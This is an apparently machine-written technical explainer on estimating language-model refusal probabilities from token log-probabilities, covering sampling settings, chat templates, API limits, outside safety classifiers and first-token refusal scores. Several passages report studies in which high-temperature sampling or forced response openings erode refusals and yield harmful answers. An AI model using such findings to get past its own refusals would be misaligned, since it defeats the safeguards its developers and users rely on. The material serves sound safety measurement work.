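# Estimating refusal and compliance probabilities from token-level log-probabilities

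## What a refusal probability is

A language model's refusal probability is the chance that its response to a fixed prompt, under fixed generation settings, counts as a refusal. Chat models normally choose their words by random draws, so the same borderline request, sent a hundred times, may produce more than ninety refusals and a few answers. Developers and safety researchers want the refusal probability for thousands of prompts, often across many versions of a model, so the amount of computation needed to estimate it matters. The direct method is to collect many responses and count the refusals. A method that takes less computation uses the probabilities that the model computes for the first words of its response, before it has written any of them, but the two methods do not always agree.

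### From tokens to the probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit. Logits can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

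Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. It is zero if the probability is 100% and negative if it is lower. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for developers, a model sorts a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut into a news category. The token for "Art" gets a log-probability of about −0.028, or a probability of 97.23%, and "Sports" gets −4.278, or 1.39%.

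The chain rule extends this from one token to a whole response. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the response, including the marker that ends it, then

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have log-probabilities of −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693. These add up to −1.022, and $e^{-1.022}$ is 0.36, the product of the three probabilities. Adding logarithms also avoids numerical underflow, since the probability of a long response is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers.

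To sample at temperature 1 is to draw the first token with exactly the softmax probabilities, append it to the text, compute the next set of probabilities, draw again, and carry on until the end marker comes up. Each complete response then appears with exactly its chain-rule probability. (The temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Any value other than 1, or any rule that discards unlikely tokens, gives a different distribution and so a different refusal probability.)

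### The definition, and two ways round it

Let a judge, which may be a rule, a classifier, another model or a person, label each finished response: $J(x,y) = 1$ if it is a refusal and 0 if not. The refusal probability is

$$R(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, J(x, y)$$

where the sum runs over every response the model could give. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the risk of a harmful output in the same way, with a classifier for harm in the judge's place. The judge is part of the definition. Two judges with different rules define two different quantities, quite apart from any mistakes either of them makes.

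Nobody can compute this sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible responses of just twenty tokens, and the judge would have to classify each one. Most of these responses have almost no probability, but even the plausible refusals are far too many to list, since many different explanations can follow each stock phrase.

One way to estimate $R(x)$ is to sample $n$ full responses, have the judge label them, and take the share of refusals. On average this share equals $R(x)$, and its standard error is $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. For a true value of 95% and 100 samples, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. This method requires $n$ generations and $n$ judgements for every prompt.

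The other way starts by sorting responses according to their opening $o$, the first token or first few tokens:

$$R(x) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid x)\; r(o, x)$$

The first factor takes little compute. For one-token openings, a single pass of the model over the prompt gives $p(o \mid x)$ for the entire vocabulary. The second factor, $r(o,x)$, is the probability that a response beginning with $o$ ends up as a refusal, which cannot be determined from the opening alone. But if $r$ is close to 1 for some openings and close to 0 for all the others, $R(x)$ is roughly the total probability of the first group and can be estimated without generating any responses.

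In an invented example, the first token "I" has probability 0.90 and leads to a refusal 98% of the time, "Here" has probability 0.08 and leads to a refusal 5% of the time, and all other first tokens together have probability 0.02 and lead to a refusal half the time. The refusal probability is then 0.882 + 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.896, so the probability of "I" alone, 0.90, is a close estimate. If "I" led to a refusal only 60% of the time ("I can help with that" also starts with "I"), the refusal probability would drop to 0.554 but the estimate would still be 0.90, so its accuracy depends on $r$.

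### Refusal, compliance and everything else

In general, a response can be a refusal, compliance or "other", and the probabilities of the three sum to one. The compliance probability equals one minus the refusal probability only if every response must be either a refusal or compliance.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 openly harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the 3,200 results. Models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%, a safety filter blocked the request in 2%, and in the remaining 77% the model replied without delivering what the prompt asked for. They labeled responses by what was delivered because this often differs from what the model says it will do. For example, a model may say it refuses and then answer anyway. The percentages are shares across many prompts and models, so they show how large each category is but not the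 probability of refusal for a single prompt.

The larger ambiguity is whether all of the 77% should count as refusals. In 39% of them, or about 30% of all responses, the model carried out a safer alternative in the same response, such as giving general information or doing a harmless version of the task. Excluding these responses from the refusals lowers the refusal rate from 77% to about 47%.

Newer training methods produce such in-between responses on purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the approach OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The model learns to give a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays at a high level and leaves out operational detail, or a refusal that points to alternatives. Yuan and colleagues argue that a plain refuse-or-comply boundary suits dual-use requests badly, because a general answer to them is harmless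 but a detailed one is not. If they are right, in-between responses should be most common on borderline requests, where a refusal probability is also most informative.

Researchers disagree on how to classify responses that fall between full refusal and full compliance. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its judge to use only two labels, counting a response that redirects the user to a safe alternative as a refusal and one that gives part of the harmful detail as compliance. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses five labels (direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance, full compliance) and counts the first four as refusal strategies. An incomplete answer with some harmful detail could therefore be compliance under the first scheme and a kind of refusal under the second. Human annotators also disagree about such cases. In *Characterizing Selective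 Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), their agreement on the "partial refusal" class was only 48.57%.

A developer therefore has to choose which event to measure before choosing a method. A developer worried about misuse wants the probability that the response contains harmful detail, so a polite redirection and a flat refusal count as the same outcome. For a developer worried about over-refusal, who wants the probability that a legitimate user gets nothing useful, they count as opposite outcomes. Both kinds of response may well open with the same words ("I can't help with that, but..."), so a method that uses only the opening will work much better for the first developer than for the second.

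### Why the opening carries information

The shortcut needs the first few tokens to settle most of the matter. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the safety-tuned chat versions of each. Their yardstick was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

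$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

One study compared a safety-tuned model with its base model on harmful answers that another model had written to 330 harmful instructions. At each token position, the study measured the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the distributions agree. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so safety tuning had mostly changed how responses begin. Once an answer was under way, the tuned model's probabilities were close to the base model's, which suggests that the refusal probability $r$ is low after an opening that starts to answer.

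In a second experiment, starting the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful outputs from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models had no safety tuning, but text that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one. Starting with only "I apologize" left the share at about 14% in both models, so a longer opening has more influence on the rest of the response. The tuned models also used very few openings. On the same benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

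These results seem a nearly ideal basis for an opening-based estimate, but they may be misleading. Both models are small and old, the divergence is measured on answers that the tuned models would almost never write, and the judge in the second experiment scored harmfulness, not refusal.

Qi and colleagues also explain why training would have this effect. People who write example responses do not write ones that begin with harmful help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful start, so training has almost nothing to correct at later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a more general reason: early tokens affect the prediction of every later token, so the training signal is strongest at early positions whatever the tuning method.

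Newer work mostly finds the same pattern in models that answer directly. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, ran 500 harmful examples through Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, and measured the divergence between the plain model and a copy with a safety instruction in its prompt. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens, decayed after position 30, and was large on words such as "Here" and "Sure". This differs from comparing a tuned model with its base, though it does follow the model's own responses. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) finds that the positions where the model is most uncertain about the next token cluster early in responses to harmful prompts and are spread more evenly for ordinary helpfulness prompts.

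The pattern comes from training, however, and other training can change it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, ordered from easy to hard. They report that this tuning affects tokens beyond the first few.

When a model writes out an assessment before it answers, the first token carries little information about whether it will refuse, and the informative position comes later. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models to assess the request, identify and justify any malicious intent, and only then refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also trains a model to assess first and decide afterwards. The divergence between its versions with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades.

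Token probabilities also miss some of the information in a model's internal activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can detect harmful content deep into a response if it uses the activations at inserted tokens of the kind that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Harmful content is much harder to detect from the activations at the generated text.

### Ranking prompts and estimating a probability

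How accurate the estimate has to be depends on its use. Screening requires the least accuracy. Someone who has 10,000 prompts but can sample responses for only 200 of them just needs to rank the prompts. Any score that always increases with the refusal probability gives the same ranking as the probability itself, even if the score is 0.6 when the true probability is 0.9.

Comparing checkpoints (saved versions of a model during or after training) requires more than other ranking tasks do, because the score has to relate to the refusal probability in the same way in both versions. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and that by early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4%. A score that counted "I'm sorry" would have shown refusals almost disappearing over those two years, even though much of the change was in the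 wording.

Log-probabilities are most attractive for detecting small changes in refusal rates. With 100 samples, a drop from 95% to 94% can't be distinguished from sampling noise, whereas a score computed directly from the model's probabilities has no sampling noise. If the wording of refusals hasn't changed, the score can show that the refusal rate changed and in which direction. Measuring the change in percentage points requires a true probability.

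Estimating residual risk, the chance that a model which nearly always refuses will comply anyway, also requires a true probability, and a very small one. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one such output a day on average. (Their footnote equates this average with the chance of at least one on a given day, which is actually about 63%.) An error of 0.001 in a refusal score would not affect a screening list, but it is a thousand times larger than a one-in-a-million probability.

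A single response per prompt doesn't show how likely a model is to refuse. The same team put 313 harmful queries to several models, first using greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at every step. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. When the team instead sampled 10,000 answers per query at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%.

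## Obtaining log-probabilities that describe the deployed model

Log-probabilities describe a deployed model only if they are computed with the same input text, weights and sampling settings as the deployment. If any of these differ, the numbers still look normal but describe a different system. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can control all three, but a customer who uses a hosted model through a company's API (an interface for sending prompts from a program) can control only some.

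### Reading the first position

A chat model doesn't receive the user's message as typed. A chat template first adds the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), markers that separate the turns, and a last marker that opens the assistant's turn. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, write the result as $p = \tau(r(x))$, where $r$ is the template, $x$ the user's prompt and $\tau$ the tokenizer, which cuts the text into tokens. With an open-weight model, the procedure is as follows:

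1. Render the conversation with the template that comes with the model, using the system prompt and reasoning setting of the deployment. Include the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
2. Convert the text to tokens, and check that the tokenizer has not added a second start-of-text marker to the one in the template.
3. Run the model once over these tokens and take the logits at the last of them, which are the model's prediction for the first token of the response.
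4. Apply the softmax. If nearly all the probability is on a space, a newline or a fixed marker, append that token and read the next position instead.

It is easy to leave out the marker that starts the assistant's turn. The model then predicts what follows the user's message, which may be more of the message or the marker itself, and the usual refusal words get very little probability. A missing system prompt is harder to notice because the predictions still look like the start of a response. Some templates also have a switch for reasoning. If it is on, the first token belongs to the reasoning and any refusal comes later. Howard and colleagues turned reasoning off in the five of their seven models that had the switch, and used the same template and setting to collect typical refusal openings and to test the models.

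Spaces matter because "I" and " I" are different tokens, each with its own probability. In OpenAI's 2023 tutorial, the word "because" appears twice in the list for one position, at 96.61% and 0.65%. The entries probably differ by a leading space that isn't visible in the printed output. The API also returns each token's bytes, which would show the difference.

If a model sometimes starts with a newline, the estimated probability of a first word has to include both the case where the word comes immediately and the case where it follows the newline. Suppose "I" has probability 0.60 at the first position, a newline has 0.30, and "I" has 0.90 after the newline. The probability that the first word is "I" is then 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.87.

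A small sample from the deployed system will expose most template errors. If the list gives "I" a probability of 0.90, about 45 of 50 sampled responses should begin with "I", with a standard error of about two. If only 20 do, the template or the settings are probably wrong.

### Raw and processed probabilities

The softmax of the model's own logits gives the raw probabilities. Most deployed systems adjust these before drawing a token. A temperature of $T$ changes them to

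$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. The probabilities after all these steps are called processed probabilities.

If two openings have raw probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula at temperature 0.5 squares them to 0.81 and 0.01, and dividing by the total of 0.82 gives 0.988 and 0.012. At temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, the first opening reaches the threshold alone, so the probabilities become 1 and 0. Top-p therefore removes the second opening completely, even if it was the one that led to compliance. The order of the steps can matter too. Temperature 2 changes the raw probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, so top-p 0.9 keeps both openings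 if it is applied after temperature, but only the first if it is applied before.

Anyone who has the full set of logits can therefore calculate the first-token distribution for any of these settings exactly, without running the model again. They can't calculate the refusal rate of whole responses from those logits alone, because the settings also change the probabilities of every later token. Suppose "I" has probability 0.9, "can't" follows it 60% of the time and "can" 40%, and only "I can't" leads to a refusal. The refusal probability is 0.54 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, "I" rises to 0.988 and "can't" to 0.692, so the refusal probability is 0.684. Rescaling only the first token would give 0.593.

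Lowering the temperature doesn't always produce more refusals. If "can't" followed "I" only 40% of the time, lowering the temperature would reduce the refusal probability from 0.36 to 0.30. In the formula that groups responses by opening, temperature changes both the probability of each opening, $p(o \mid x)$, and the chance that the opening leads to a refusal, $r(o,x)$. Estimating $r(o,x)$ normally requires full responses sampled at the new temperature.

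Howard and colleagues measured how often models still refuse at high temperatures. They gave 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal, to seven open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three safety classifiers judged the responses by majority vote. At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the responses were still refusals, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and datasets.

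The chance of at least one failure in ten responses was much higher. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal at temperature 2.0, and between 3.2% and 17.2% did even at temperature 1.0. Refusals fell unevenly as the temperature rose. On the largest dataset, Qwen3.8-27B kept 94.5% of its refusals at temperature 1.0, 92.8% at 1.5 and 84.0% at 2.0.

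These figures cover only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. They leave out any new refusals on the other prompts, so they don't measure the change in the overall refusal probability. Incoherent text also counts as a lost refusal, so the missing 8.1% isn't all compliance. Comparing models is difficult too, because each had its own top-p or top-k setting. Llama-3.1-8B needed a different truncation rule because, with its default top-p of 0.9, it produced degenerate text in 70.5% of responses at temperature 1.5 and in 99.97% at 2.0.

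Temperature also changes the wording of refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, Howard and colleagues found that 43% of responses at temperature 2.0 departed from the greedy refusal's opening within four tokens, but about half of those used other refusal wording. A score that tracks only the usual opening would therefore overstate the drop in refusals at high temperature.

### Truncated lists

Hosted interfaces return only the most probable tokens at each position, so the first-token refusal score can often be given only as a range. Suppose an interface returns 20 tokens whose probabilities sum to 0.97, and the refusal tokens among them sum to 0.62. The other tokens in the vocabulary share the remaining 0.03, so the score is between 0.62, if none of them is a refusal token, and 0.65, if all of them are.

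The range can often be narrower, because no unlisted token can be more probable than the last one on the list. If the last listed token has probability 0.001 and the list omits four members of the refusal token set (the tokens chosen because refusals usually start with one of them), those four add at most 0.004. The score then lies between 0.62 and 0.624.

A program that treats missing tokens as zeros reports the lower end of the range as its estimate. This is most harmful when comparing checkpoints, because a refusal token can drop from 20th to 21st place with almost no change in probability, and the score then loses the token's entire probability. For rare openings, the list may contain no useful information, because if it stops at 0.001, a missing token could have a probability of 0.0009 or one in a million. Zero is correct only for processed probabilities, and only if top-k or top-p removed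 the token.

Truncated lists also limit rescaling to other temperatures, because the denominator in the formula includes every token. The missing tokens matter less below temperature 1, since small probabilities shrink the most, but above it they can account for most of the total. For example, suppose the missing 0.03 is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. At temperature 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability. The square roots add up to about 55 for the unlisted tokens and at most 4.4 for the 20 listed ones, so the unlisted tokens would have more than 90% of the probability.

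This problem does not arise when a model samples with top-k 20, as the three Qwen models did in Howard and colleagues' experiments. The sampler discards every token ranked below 20th, so the top 20 raw probabilities are enough to calculate the first-token distribution at any temperature, provided that no repetition penalty changes the ranking.

### What the interfaces return in late 2026

OpenAI's chat interface returns up to 20 alternative tokens per position, compared with five in 2023. According to the interface's reference page, *Create chat completion*, the list may be shorter than requested, which widens the bounds.

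Reasoning models are much more restricted. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities or choose a temperature or top-p value only with the reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable models in the family, don't have the "none" setting, so their log-probabilities are unavailable. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but Terra reasons at "medium" effort by default, so its log-probabilities don't describe its default mode. Reasoning could make the model refuse more or less often, and finding out which would require sampling responses from both modes.

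Google appears to have withdrawn log-probabilities from its newer Gemini models. Dong (2025) announced the feature for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. A user called J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that log-probabilities worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for the two newer models. A reply said this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that preview versions had returned log-probabilities until requests suddenly began to fail. These reports agree, but forum posts are weaker evidence than official documentation, and the reply doesn't show whether its writer works for Google.

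Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, offers up to 20 alternatives per token. If a token's probability is 0.7, any model will draw it 70% of the time at temperature 1, but models differ in how often that token leads to a refusal. Together AI warns customers that a value of 0.7 from one model family doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another, which is true of refusals but not of sampling.

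Someone who runs an open-weight model has access to all the logits but still has to know which probabilities the software reports. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, can report raw log-probabilities, processed log-probabilities, raw logits or processed logits. The default is raw log-probabilities, which vLLM computes before applying temperature or penalties. A developer who samples at temperature 0.5 and reads the default output would get a probability of 0.9 for the opening in the earlier example, although the model samples it 98.8% of the time. A new version of the engine introduced this default, so scores from the old version may not be comparable.

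OpenAI's reference page doesn't specify whether its log-probabilities are raw or processed. A simple test, for any interface that allows it, is to send the same prompt at two temperatures. If the log-probabilities stay the same apart from tiny differences, they don't include the effect of temperature.

### Numerical variation and silent updates

A score computed from log-probabilities has no sampling noise, but it can still vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together, or on whether it has cached earlier work on the same prompt. Howard and colleagues noticed that vLLM's greedy output occasionally changed with the contents of the cache.

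If a token's logit shifts by a small amount $\delta$ relative to all the others, its probability changes by roughly

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

A shift of 0.01 in log-odds changes a probability of 0.9 by about 0.0009 and one of 0.5 by 0.0025. This hardly affects a first-token score, but it can affect greedy decoding much more. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny shift can change which one is picked, and a refusal may become an answer. Repeating the measurement under different server loads shows how large a difference between two checkpoints must be to distinguish it from this variation.

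Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen, to save memory. This changes the weights, so averaging over repeated runs can't remove its effect. If quantization raised a refusal token's logit by 0.2 relative to the other tokens, a probability of 0.90 would become 0.917. The size and direction of the effect may differ from prompt to prompt, so researchers should take log-probabilities from the same quantized version that users receive.

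The company hosting a model can change its weights or software without notice. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that identical requests produce identical results. It used to offer a seed parameter for more repeatable sampling and a "system fingerprint" that helped developers notice changes in its servers, but its reference page now marks both as deprecated. Developers can instead send a fixed set of control prompts with every round of measurements and record the date. If scores on the control prompts change when nothing has changed on the developer's side, the service has probably changed.

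### Refusals made outside the model

Many deployed systems include safety classifiers, separate models that screen prompts or responses. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, classifiers for cyber and biology misuse run while the older GPT-5.6 models generate a response, and can block it midway, even on legitimate work. The main model's log-probabilities do not include the chance of such a block because they measure only how likely the model itself is to produce each token.

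Suppose the main model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time, and a classifier blocks three quarters of the remaining responses. Users then get a refusal or a block 60% + 30% = 90% of the time, but even a perfect estimate from the main model's log-probabilities would be 60%. If the classifier instead rejects the prompt before the main model runs, the system's refusal probability is 100%, whatever the main model would have done.

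A similar problem arises when a system sends flagged prompts to a fallback model, usually a more cautious one. The main model's log-probabilities then describe a response that the user never receives. An estimate would also require the fallback model's log-probabilities and the probability that the prompt is sent to it.

The decoding software can also determine whether a deployed system refuses. Howard and colleagues propose a method that first generates a short greedy opening. If this looks like a refusal, the system completes and returns the greedy response. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples at high temperature. At temperature 2.0, this raised the average share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%, without changing the models or their raw log-probabilities.

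## Reading refusal off the first token

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) introduced the first-token refusal score that several later papers use. The paper studies how 13 open-weight chat models represent refusal internally, and the score was a quick way to check whether a model was likely to refuse an instruction.

### From a model's refusals to a score

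The method starts with a look at how the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues found that each model begins most of its refusals with one or two stock phrases. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they averaged the first-token probabilities over 128 harmful instructions and, separately, over 128 harmless ones. Its refusals generally began with "I". The tokens that start a model's stock phrases form its refusal token set, written $A$ here, and the score is their total probability:

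$$S(x) = \sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid x)$$

The sets are tiny. Each number below is a token's ID, its place in the model's vocabulary.

| Model family | Refusal token set | Phrases the tokens begin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | 40, 2121 | "I'm sorry", "As an AI" |
| Gemma IT | 235285 | "I cannot" |
| Yi Chat | 59597 | "I'm sorry" |
| Llama 2 Chat | 306 | "I cannot" |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40 | "I cannot" |

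The token that begins "I cannot" has a different ID in Llama 2 and Llama 3, so a set of refusal token IDs for one tokenizer can't be reused with another, even when the models word their refusals the same way.

The last step converts the score to log-odds:

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{S(x)}{1 - S(x)}$$

Converting scores to log-odds makes differences between very high scores easier to see. Scores of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.999 become 0, 4.60 and 6.91. Adding up the probabilities outside the set is a safer way to compute $1 - S$ than subtracting, because subtraction can round a very small difference to zero. Averaging log-odds can also give a different result from averaging scores. If two prompts have scores of 0.5 and 0.9999, their log-odds are 0 and 9.21. The average log-odds, 4.61, corresponds to a score of 0.99, but the average score is only 0.75.

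Arditi and colleagues present the score as a proxy that takes little compute. They write that the most accurate way to tell whether a model refuses is to generate a full response with greedy decoding and assess the text. This method takes account of everything after the first token, but it gives a yes or no for a single response, so it isn't a refusal probability either.

They also used the score to filter their data. They dropped harmful instructions with negative log-odds, which the model seemed likely to answer, and harmless ones with positive log-odds. This is a reasonable way to collect clear cases, but it also removes the prompts on which the model's behavior is least predictable, so their results on the filtered data are weak evidence about borderline requests.

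### The error of the score

The refusal probability $R(x)$ is the sum of $p(t \mid x)\, r(t,x)$ over all first tokens $t$, where $r(t,x)$ is again the chance that a response with that opening ends up as a refusal. Splitting this sum into tokens inside and outside the set, and subtracting it from the score, gives the exact error:

$$S(x) - R(x) = \sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid x)\,\bigl(1 - r(t,x)\bigr) \;-\; \sum_{t \notin A} p(t \mid x)\, r(t,x)$$

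The sum over the set is the overcount, which is the probability of a response that begins like a refusal but isn't one. The estimate also misses refusals that begin some other way, and their total probability is the undercount, given by the sum over all other tokens.

Take an invented model whose refusal token set is "I" and "Sorry":

| First token | Probability $p$ | Refusal probability $r$ | $p \times r$ |
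|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Here" | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "While" | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| All others | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.72 |

The score is 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75, and the true refusal probability is 0.72. The score overcounts refusals by 0.07, all from responses that start with "I", and undercounts them by 0.04, from responses that start with "While" or one of the rare tokens. It misclassifies 11% of the responses but is only three percentage points too high, because the two errors happen to partly cancel.

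That cancellation can disappear when the model changes. If a later checkpoint begins with "I" 50% of the time and "While" 26% of the time, and everything else in the table stays the same, the refusal probability falls from 0.72 to 0.64, but the score falls from 0.75 to 0.55. A developer who relied on the score would report a drop of 20 percentage points instead of 8.

The same set of tokens can greatly overestimate refusal on another model. If ordinary answers often began with "I'd be happy to help" and only 10% of responses beginning with "I" were refusals, the refusal probability would be 0.16, but the score would still be 0.75.

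If the values of $r$ are known to be close to 0 or 1, the error is limited. Suppose at least 98% of responses beginning with a token in the set are refusals, and at most 2% of all others are. A score of 0.95 then means a refusal probability between 0.931 and 0.951, and a score of 0.9999 means one between about 0.980 and 0.9999. At the higher score, even if every response that isn't a refusal complies, the compliance probability could be anywhere from about one in ten thousand to one in fifty. Scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 are far apart in log-odds, but the difference may be unrelated to how often the model complies.

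### How selective single tokens are

Real values of $r$ have to come from responses. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide some of the largest counts in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They took open-ended versions of 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and asked Llama-3.1-8B each one ten times and Qwen3-8B each one eight times. For Llama, the refusal token was "I", which began 99.5% of the 3,713 refusals and 1.7% of the 32,967 other responses. For Qwen, the refusal tokens were "I" and "As", which began 94.4% of the 375 refusals and 0.8% of the 28,969 other responses.

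These percentages give the probability of the token given a refusal, but the score $r$ depends on the probability of a refusal given the token. About 3,694 refusals and 560 other responses from Llama began with "I", so about 87% of the responses with that opening were refusals. For Qwen the figure is only about 60%, or 354 out of 586.

The reason is that refusals were rare in this experiment. If $\pi$ is the share of responses that are refusals, $a$ the share of refusals that begin with the token and $b$ the share of other responses that do, then

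$$r = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\, b}$$

Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1.3%. If refusals made up half of all responses and $a$ and $b$ stayed the same, $r$ would rise to about 98% for Llama and 99% for Qwen. A token set that works well on openly harmful requests may therefore badly overcount refusals on prompts the model usually answers, including those in any over-refusal test.

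Over the whole experiment, 11.6% of Llama's responses began with the refusal token and 10.1% were refusals. For Qwen, the shares were 2.0% and 1.3%. Almost all of the error comes from counting responses that began with the token but were not refusals. The error is less than two percentage points for both models, but for Qwen it is more than half of the true refusal rate.

Epifantsev and colleagues labelled refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot", so some of the apparent overcount could be unusually worded refusals that were labelled "other". They also sampled at temperature 0.7. Their counts pool all the questions, so $r$ may be much higher on some questions than on others.

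The token "I" is similarly common in older Llama models. In *SDialog*, a paper about a chat-system toolkit, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) averaged the first-token probabilities of Llama 3 8B Instruct over harmful and harmless requests. "I" averaged 0.95 on the harmful requests. On the harmless ones, the most probable token, "Here", averaged only 0.26, because ordinary answers begin in many ways.

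These averages compare types of request, not judged responses, so they don't show how often "I" led to a refusal. An average of 0.95 could mean that the model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 on every harmful request, or nearly 1 on 95% of them and nearly 0 on the rest. In the second case, the average would hide the few requests that almost always get some other opening.

The cleanest separation comes from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes audio as well as text. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), all 300 of its refusals began with "I'm", and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I". The true rate among compliant answers could still be above zero. When an event fails to occur in $n$ independent trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence range for its probability is about $3/n$, which is 1.7% for 180 answers. Also, 60 of the 180 came from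 a version of the model whose internal activations the researchers had altered, so they aren't a sample of its normal behavior.

Even a typical refusal opening can predict refusal only moderately well on a harder test. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares the log-probability of a slightly longer opening, "I can't", with labelled responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts. The phrase began about 88% of refusals. But on a balanced sample, only 76.4% of the time did a refused prompt score higher than an answered one (an AUROC of 0.764, where 0.5 is chance). The labels came from a language model and human reviewers, who counted redirections and selective answers as refusals, and these may well open differently. The model had also answered 37.3% of the harmful prompts, so a score couldn't do well just by separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

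### Comparing refusal tokens with compliance tokens

A common variant adds a second list, $C$, of tokens that usually begin compliant answers, and takes the difference between the two groups of logits:

$$G(x) = \log \sum_{t \in A} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t} = \log \frac{\sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid x)}{\sum_{t \in C} p(t \mid x)}$$

The softmax denominator cancels because it is the same for every token, so the margin $G$ depends only on how the probability divides between the two lists. The audio study uses "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "As", "Cannot", "No" and a fragment of "Apologize" or "Apologies" for refusal, and "Sure", "Here", "Certainly", "Okay", "To", "Yes" and "Of" for compliance, each with and without a leading space. The researchers fixed the words before their experiments and looked up the token IDs separately for each model. They warn that controlling this margin doesn't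 imply controlling what the model does, and they judge full responses separately.

The margin is useful for detecting a shift between refusing and complying when uninformative tokens take up much of the probability, but it is a poor estimate of the refusal probability. Converting $G$ back to a probability gives the refusal list's share of the two lists' combined probability. In the five-token example, with "Here" as the only compliance token, this share is 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83, which is further from the true 0.72 than the original score of 0.75.

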